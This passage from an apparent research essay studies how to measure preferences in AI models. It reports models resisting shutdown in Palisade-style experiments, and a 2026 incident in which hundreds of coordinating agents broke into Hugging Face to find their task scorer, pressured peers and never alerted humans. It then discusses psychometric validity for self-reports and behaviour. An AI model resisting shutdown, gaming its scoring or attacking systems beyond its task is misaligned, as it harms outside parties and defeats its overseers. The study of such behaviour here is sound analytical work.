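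Palisade ran a follow-up with clearer instructions. Compliance rose, but some resistance remained. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's new prompts in its own version of the experiment and found that they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts. The researchers concluded that the behaviour depends too much on exact wording to be good evidence of a drive to survive, although neither set of results rules out a mild preference for staying on.

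One commenter on the post objected that ambiguity was the wrong explanation. The commenter argued that staying on helps with almost any task, so a model that works this out has a reason to resist shutdown, and a clear instruction may outweigh that reason without removing it. The commenter added that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut a capable agent might find. Someone replied on behalf of the research that a model that doesn't seek to preserve itself in general may still resist a shutdown that would stop its current task, and that this narrower motive is enough to explain the results.

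No model resisted when the shutdown came after the task, which supports the narrower explanation. A model that valued running for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist then as before. However, all the models had been asked to shut down, and one with a mild preference to keep running might still have complied. Researchers could test this further by telling the model that another copy will finish the maths problems. If it only wants the problems solved, it should stop resisting. If it still resists, it may want to solve them itself or to keep running, and a shutdown after the last problem would help show which.

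### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents in the July 2026 tests were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to some of its internal systems and private data.

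These numbers come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry for METR, which evaluates AI systems. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of the agents wanted to know how OpenAI would score their tasks, though someone who knew only the outcome might conclude that they wanted Hugging Face's data. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. The agents had found another way to get the correct answers, but believed that a scorer would read their records and reject the answers, so they hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face.

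OpenAI had no such scorer, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. So the attack depended on a false belief as well as a goal. Agents that wanted to pass just as much but understood the scoring would have had little reason to attack anyone.

The investigators looked for evidence of motive by having an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent's reasoning could receive more than one label.

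| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The labeller judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or earlier records for about 30. OpenAI's report emphasizes solutions more, and describes the agents as looking for answers online. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because most agents had both labels. The labeller gave 97 agents the scorer label and 89 the label for solutions or earlier records, so at least 86 had both. Wijk and colleagues also say the two motives were often hard to separate.

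The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail, and they found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which assigned the labels, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose records it was reading. The labels also rely on the agents' written reasoning, which is a kind of self-report and may leave out some of what influenced them. The investigators couldn't question the research model, and their work didn't cover how it had acquired these habits in training.

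OpenAI's investigation of what led to the attack found that no model had solved 198 of its 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), but that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The faulty tasks are therefore an important part of the explanation, though some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible.

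Agents that OpenAI allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the board. They may have been more determined, but they also had more time to come across it. OpenAI's review of the research model's training provides stronger evidence of a learned tendency. In one training run that contributed to the model, it increasingly probed systems it wasn't supposed to touch and sometimes earned rewards for doing so.

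Unclear instructions explain much less here than in the shutdown experiment. The task said that only the specified weakness counted, and agents often acknowledged that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One agent justified continuing by saying, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. But they read the same messages, had similar tasks and mostly ran the same model, so this is closer to evidence from one spreading attack than from hundreds of separate decisions. The investigators studied only records from agents that had used a message board, so they couldn't compare these agents with others that had similar tasks but never found one.

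The scaffold also had a large effect. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold with its production harness and system prompt. That resembles the drop between the invented scaffolds A and B. But OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, and its production prompts encourage models to stay within bounds, so the drop may have come from the prompt, the harness or both.

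The agents' failure to report problems is also hard to interpret. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Some noted that they had no obvious way to report anything. Their silence would be better evidence of a preference if they'd had a working button for reporting problems and hadn't used it, although they also didn't look for other ways to report.

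### Whether a group can have a preference

A group can reach a decision that every member would reject alone. For example, three agents might follow a rule to attack a system only if an attack would be useful, safe and permitted, and vote on each condition separately.

| | Useful | Safe | Permitted | Would attack alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
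| Agent 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The group attacks |

This is a version of what philosophers call the discursive dilemma. If the group repeatedly made decisions like this, an observer could predict them from the voting rule and the votes, but not from what any one agent would do alone. The group could then be said to have a preference in the same limited sense as an agent does, without needing a mind of its own.

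The Hugging Face incident isn't a clear example of this, because many of the group's members shared its goal. Agents with impossible tasks usually found the board because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Working together made them more capable by letting them share discoveries, divide the work and attempt things that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent could not have done.

Self-sacrifice is the best candidate for a preference that belonged to the group. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help only the others. One coordinating agent had others recruit volunteers, often agents with little time left, and the recruiters sometimes pressured them. One volunteer reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

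That reasoning still belongs to one agent, and it is evidence that the agent was disposed to defer to or help others. Many volunteers also believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they thought they had little to lose. Another agent called off its experiment because the risk to its task was too high. These agents were weighing their own success against the group's, which we can describe without attributing a preference to the group.

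Individual decisions also explain some of the group's restraint. One agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent obeyed. The board's custom of allowing vetoes affected the result, but the objection came from a single agent.

If a group has a preference of its own, we might expect that preference to survive a change of members. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on July 6, and agents in new runs built others two days later. The new boards may reflect a persistent group aim, but new copies of the research model could also have built them out of habit, because OpenAI had trained it while agents were already using such boards. When most members are copies of one model, a group preference is very hard to tell apart from a preference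 of the model.

A proper test would start by comparing three groups of agents with the same tasks and budget: agents that work alone, agents that work alone but have the board's discoveries as plain notes, and agents that can exchange messages. If the agents with notes attacked as often as those with messages, information would be enough to explain the attack. If only the agents with messages attacked, their peers' requests or example must have mattered, but each agent might still just be inclined to go along with others.

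To show that the preference belongs to the group, researchers would have to rule that out too. They could measure how each agent responds to particular requests and to its peers' actions, and check whether these responses are enough to explain what the group does. They could also build groups from different models, replace members partway through and block the group's usual way of pursuing its aim. They could reasonably conclude that the group has a preference if it kept returning to the same aim while its members, tested individually, favoured another. Changing how the group makes decisions should then change what it does. In the example of the three agents, a direct vote on whether to attack would prevent the attack without changing any agent's mind.

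## What agreement between methods would establish

Suppose the assistant says it prefers short jobs, picks them when it has to do the work it chooses, and leaves names out of long lists when nobody has offered it a choice. Taken alone, the statement could be a trained answer, the choices could reflect doubts about getting a long list right, and the omissions could come from a fault in the scaffold. None of these explains all three results very well, so agreement between the methods is better evidence of a preference than any single result. It is weaker evidence if the methods could have gone wrong in the same way.

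### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have long had this problem with personality tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959) asked for two kinds of evidence of construct validity in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. **Convergent validity** is agreement between different methods of measuring the same thing. **Discriminant validity** is the absence of close agreement between measures of things that ought to differ. If a questionnaire on honesty ranks people in the same order as one on courtesy, it has probably measured something else, such as how much they want others to like them.

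In one of Campbell and Fiske's examples, schoolchildren rated each other on courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. Ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, while ratings and test scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. Children with a good reputation evidently got high marks for everything, so the researchers could learn little about any particular trait from the ratings.

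Measures of behaviour can have the same fault. Another experiment used an obstruction box and an activity wheel to measure how strongly rats responded to hunger and thirst. Hunger in the box correlated with hunger on the wheel at 0.48, but hunger and thirst on the wheel correlated at 0.87, about as closely as two measurements of the same drive. Some rats probably ran more than others whether they were hungry or thirsty. An agent's record can mislead similarly, because an agent that does more of everything will seem to have many strong preferences.

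### Two preferences and three methods

To check for both kinds of validity, researchers need at least two preferences and two methods. Suppose they study 60 models and measure a preference for short jobs over long ones and a preference for asking the user over guessing. They measure each by self-report, by consequential choice and from agent records, which gives six scores per model and 15 correlations between pairs of scores. The columns of the table show two results they might get, using invented numbers.

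| Scores compared | Real dispositions | Shared method only |
|---|---|---|
| Short jobs: self-report and choice | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Short jobs: self-report and record | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Short jobs: choice and record | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Asking first: self-report and choice | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Asking first: self-report and record | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Asking first: choice and record | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Short jobs and asking first, both by self-report | 0.15 | 0.71 |
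| Short jobs and asking first, both by choice | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Short jobs and asking first, both from records | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Different preference and different method (average of six) | 0.05 | 0.07 |

If the results look like the middle column, a model that says it likes short jobs also tends to pick them and to cut long ones short, but we can't infer much from this about whether it asks questions. If they look like the right-hand column, a model's score depends mostly on how the researchers measured it. For example, a model that agrees with every statement would report liking both short jobs and asking questions. A model that always picks the first option would also seem to have both preferences if the short job and the chance to ask were always listed first.

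Under Campbell and Fiske's criteria, correlations between measurements of the same preference by different methods should be clearly above zero. They should also be higher than correlations between different preferences measured by different methods, and ideally higher than those between different preferences measured by the same method. Finally, the pattern of correlations among preferences should be the same whichever method is used, which can be tested only with at least three preferences. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests rarely met all these criteria.

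The first criterion isn't enough on its own. Suppose self-reports and records of the same preference correlate at 0.50, but self-reports of that preference also correlate at 0.45 with records of a different preference. The 0.45 suggests that something is raising all the scores together, which makes the 0.50 weaker evidence that the two methods agree about that particular preference.

Researchers studying only one model can't correlate scores across models, but they can compare how the model ranks many tasks in its self-reports with how it ranks them in its choices. They can then use other models' self-reports to control for tastes that most assistants share.

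### Why independence matters

Suppose that before any test, a researcher puts the chance that the assistant has a real disposition towards short jobs at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Each method then gives a result that is twice as likely if the disposition exists as if it doesn't. If the three methods are independent, she multiplies the odds by two for each:

1/4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2.

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of 67%. But suppose the self-report and the choice both repeat one trained script. Once she has seen the first, the second tells her nothing new, so she has only two pieces of evidence:

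1/4 × 2 × 2 = 1.

That is a probability of 50%. If the script also shaped the agent's record, she would have only one piece of evidence, and the probability would be 33%. Twenty more questionnaires that drew on the same script would leave the probability at 33%.

Real methods usually overlap only partly, so the answer would normally fall between these figures. Repeating a method is still useful because it averages out random variation. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with no sharp line between them. Asking an agent the same question in five wordings mostly tests reliability. Comparing its answer with what it does in a customer database is closer to a test of validity.

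Campbell and Fiske's best data show how observers can lose their independence. Trainee clinical psychologists rated themselves and their teammates on 22 traits, and staff also rated the trainees. For assertiveness, staff ratings correlated with teammate ratings at 0.71, but teammate ratings correlated with self-ratings at only 0.46. The staff had seen the other ratings before making their own, which could have raised their agreement with teammates. Campbell and Fiske list other reasons for the closer agreement, including that staff and teammates both saw the trainees from the outside, but 0.46 is the safer estimate of how well independent methods agree.

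### Causes that methods can share

A model trained on a description of a character who likes concise work could learn from it both to say that it likes short jobs and to pick them when asked to choose. In that case, neither result would confirm the other. Different models also learn from much of the same writing, so agreement between models isn't independent evidence either.

**Persona.** If every test uses a system prompt that describes a brisk, efficient helper, all three methods may be measuring the prompt's effect. Checking for discriminant validity doesn't help much here, because the prompt could raise every score for short jobs and leave the scores for asking questions unchanged, which is what the middle column of the table shows. The check detects causes that affect many preferences at once, but it misses a prompt that affects only one.

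Self-reports and choices usually share a prompt format, a short answer to a direct question, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement of either with an agent's record. Putting both measures in one conversation makes them even less independent. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* asked 11 models how they intended to behave in a task and then gave them the task, either in the same conversation or in a new one. For sycophancy, defined here as going along with what others say, intentions and behaviour correlated at 0.47 in the same conversation and −0.07 in separate ones. Stated intentions stayed fairly similar between the two set-ups (0.59), but behaviour in one was unrelated to behaviour in the other (−0.02). In the same-conversation set-up, the models apparently acted on the stated intentions they could still see.

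The result varied by task. For honesty, which the study measured by how well models handled their own confidence, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 when the conversations were separate. Priming within the conversation can't account for the correlation that remained. But across all tasks combined, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations.

Researchers often use language models to judge behaviour, and a judge may share assumptions with the model it scores. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduces a questionnaire about things assistants do, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for. It compares models' answers with ratings of 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. Three language models rated the replies, and people rated 300 of them. On responsiveness, or how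 far a model adapts to and engages with the user, self-reports correlated with the model judges' ratings at 0.53 but with people's at only 0.18. With the model judges' ratings alone, models would have seemed to describe their own responsiveness quite well.

People's and judges' ratings correlated at 0.59, so the judges weren't simply wrong. If one disposition lay behind all three scores and nothing else linked them, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should have been at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.3. It was lower, which suggests that something influences both self-reports and judges' ratings but not people's. The length and formatting of the replies didn't explain the gap, and no judge rated models from its own developer. Contreras considers the shared influence suggested but not established, because with 25 models the gap could be due to chance.

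### How noise hides agreement

Shared causes make methods agree too much. Random error has the opposite effect, and a researcher who ignores it may reject a measure that works. The formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B),

where the true correlation is the one that two perfectly reliable measures would give. Chiu and colleagues' consistency figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.55 for its stated values and 0.762 for its decisions, can serve as rough reliabilities. Since √(0.55 × 0.762) = 0.65, perfect agreement between two such measures would appear as a correlation of only about 0.65. An observed correlation of 0.5 would then be about three quarters of the highest possible value.

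Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability gives an estimate of the true correlation. Contreras did this for verbosity, where self-reports correlated with people's ratings at 0.40. The ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, so the observed correlation could hardly have exceeded 0.55, and the corrected figure is 0.71. This is only weak evidence of good self-knowledge, because the 95% interval for the original 0.40 ran from −0.18 to 0.70 and the correction doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Contreras calculates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models, twice as many as he had.

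Noise can't explain every low correlation. People's ratings were most reliable for guardedness (caution and a readiness to refuse). With a reliability of 0.62, these ratings could have correlated with self-reports at nearly 0.8, but the correlation was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as far more guarded.

The correction also assumes that the errors are random. A model that always picks the first option and a judge with a fixed bias both produce very reliable scores. If two methods share such an error, their correlation is already too high, and the correction raises it further.

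### When the methods disagree

Disagreement that is too large to be noise can show where to look next.

| Pattern | Likely explanations | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Choices and records agree, self-report differs | The answer is a script, or the model can't describe the tendency | Train a copy to have the opposite tendency and ask again |
| Self-report and choices agree, records differ | The preference appears only when someone asks, or the agent's instructions outweigh it | Run the agent in another scaffold and count attempts as well as results |
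| Self-report and records agree, choices differ | The order of the options matters, or they differ in some other way, such as the risk of mistakes | Reverse the order and match the options more closely |
| None of them agree | The measures are poor, or there is no single preference | Measure the reliability of each method |

We'd expect the second pattern if self-reports and choices measured a real preference that had little effect on work. That fits the experiments in which promised rewards didn't improve the writing.

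Campbell and Fiske list three possible reasons why two methods fail to agree: neither method is adequate, one of them measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing. For example, an assistant could avoid long replies in a chat and skip checks as an agent for unrelated reasons, and the researcher would then be wrong to call both a preference for short jobs. Campbell and Fiske note that this kind of failure can lead to better concepts.

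A stable negative correlation between what models say and what they do is more informative than no correlation. In a test of implicit bias, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* found that the more strongly models said they intended to sort words without bias, the more stereotyped their sorting was. The correlation was −0.59 when both were measured in the same conversation and −0.66 when they were measured in separate ones. The statements shouldn't be taken at face value, but someone who knew about the reversal could use them to predict the behaviour.

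### What agreement would support

If self-reports, choices and records agree, and the researchers have dealt with shared causes, the most modest conclusion is that the assistant will probably favour short jobs in other settings that resemble the ones tested. Only further tests can show how far this prediction extends, because three settings that agree may all differ from a fourth. For many purposes, such a prediction is enough. A company that wants to know whether its customer records are safe, for example, needs to know what the assistant will do, whatever the reason.

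A stronger conclusion is that the answers, choices and omissions share a cause inside the model. Agreement across separate conversations supports this better than agreement within one, but training could also have produced three separate habits that happen to match. Researchers could test this by training a copy only to choose long jobs, or by steering its activations, and checking whether its self-reports and records also change. If they do, the three probably share a cause.

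Even if the same cause explains what an assistant says, chooses and does, that cause need not be a motive. A general tendency to produce short text could make the assistant rate short jobs highly, pick them and stop early on long lists, without aiming to avoid work. To test whether it is avoiding work, researchers could give it a tool that sorts a list of any length in one step. If it had been, it should now be as willing to take the long list as the short one.

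How much evidence this step requires depends on the definition of a goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young count a system as having a goal if saying so helps to predict its behavioural tendencies. By that standard, good predictions are most of the evidence needed, and the test with the sorting tool only shows which goal predicts best. Someone who thinks a motive must be an internal state that guides the system's actions also needs evidence of a common cause.

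Agreement between methods wouldn't establish that the assistant has interests that matter morally, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. More tests of the same kind won't settle that question, because the answer depends on what makes something good or bad for anyone.

### The welfare argument

Tagliabue and Dung suppose that language models might be capable of welfare and ask how we could measure it if they are. They explicitly assume that a being is better off, other things being equal, when more of its preferences are satisfied, but they leave open whether satisfying preferences is part of welfare or only a cause of it. One measure alone is easy to dismiss, but they argue that if several independent measures agree across many conditions, the most plausible explanation is that all of them measure the same thing.

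The main evidence is the match between what two Claude models said interested them and which letters they chose to read. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this is one trait measured by two methods, and they warn that such partial evidence can make a measure look better than it is. The experiment didn't test a second preference that the models could be expected to lack, and the letters differed in tone as well as subject. The match is therefore evidence of convergent validity, but it provides little evidence about discriminant validity.

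Tagliabue and Dung are uncertain whether they measured welfare at all. Their method assumes that models can introspect on their preferences and are somewhat inclined to report them accurately, and that the models' choices reflect those preferences rather than a habit of pleasing people. They also say that if having a preference requires consciousness or a particular internal structure, their results aren't strong evidence that the models have preferences.

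Tagliabue and Dung also argue that their measures are more likely to miss welfare states than to find ones that aren't there. A model might have preferences it can't report, so a negative result is weak evidence that it has none. Positive results can also mislead, because a model could consistently play a character, saying and choosing what the character would. They reply that if models merely adopted roles, we'd expect their behaviour to be less coherent, because they would adopt different roles in different conversations. But they accept that the role-playing view can be adjusted to fit their results.

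The role-playing view also predicts coherence, with little adjustment, because developers train an assistant to play nearly the same character in every conversation. Models playing assigned characters can produce convergence between methods and much of the expected discrimination between traits. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's first three criteria to language models that play users with particular personas. Measures of the same trait by different methods correlated at 0.73 on average, and 68% of 360 tests met all three criteria. On two other datasets, 75% and 63% of tests did.

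Tagliabue and Dung suggest that comparing questionnaire answers with non-verbal behaviour or internal activations could help distinguish internal states from role-playing. Behaviour is the weaker check, because playing a character can shape what a model does as well as what it says. Activations might show whether the same internal state guides every persona, although the preferences measured with a probe in Gemma changed with the persona.

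The objection matters much less for safety. An assistant that plays someone who cuts corners will lose the same customer records as one that really dislikes long lists. The difference would affect the fix, since changing the persona might be enough in the first case.

### A test procedure

Researchers could test whether one assistant prefers short jobs, jobs with an even reference number, and asking the user over guessing, using a dozen other models for comparison. Nobody expects the assistant to care about even numbers, so if all three methods indicate that it does, something in the methods is producing the agreement. The preference for asking the user is a more realistic comparison, but no finite set of comparisons can show that a preference for short jobs is distinct from everything else.

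Each method should have its own wording, conversations and scorer. For example, a program could count missing names, and people could check whether the agent asked a question. No language model should score more than one method. The researchers should run each method on two separate sets of tasks to estimate its reliability. Otherwise they won't know whether a correlation of 0.5 between methods is low or close to the maximum their reliability allows.

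Researchers would then use the self-reports to predict the choices, and record the prediction before collecting the choices. Data from the comparison models might show, for instance, that a model that rates short jobs two points above long ones picks the short job about 70% of the time. They would predict the agent's record from its choices in the same way. Each prediction needs a baseline that ignores the assistant's own results and uses the average of the other models. If the baseline is just as accurate, the assistant's own results have not improved the prediction.

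Next, the researchers would repeat all three measurements with two personas in each of two scaffolds. Neither persona's description should mention effort or length. If all three methods show the preference changing with the persona, it probably belongs to the persona. If only the self-report changes, the persona has altered how the assistant describes itself. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* found something similar with 30 personas, which mostly made self-reports more consistent between conversations but didn't bring any model's behaviour into line with its self-reports. If only the agent's record changes, and it changes with the scaffold, the researchers should examine the tools and instructions before the model.

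The researchers should also decide beforehand what would count against the hypothesis. They might require its predictions to be more accurate than rival predictions in both scaffolds. They should also set a limit on how often the assistant can pick even reference numbers before they question the results. In about 95% of tests with 200 choices each, an assistant that doesn't care about reference numbers should pick the even one between 43% and 57% of the time. If it picks the even one 70% of the time, either the choice task is faulty or the assistant has a very odd preference, and the researchers should find out which before they interpret its choices of short jobs.
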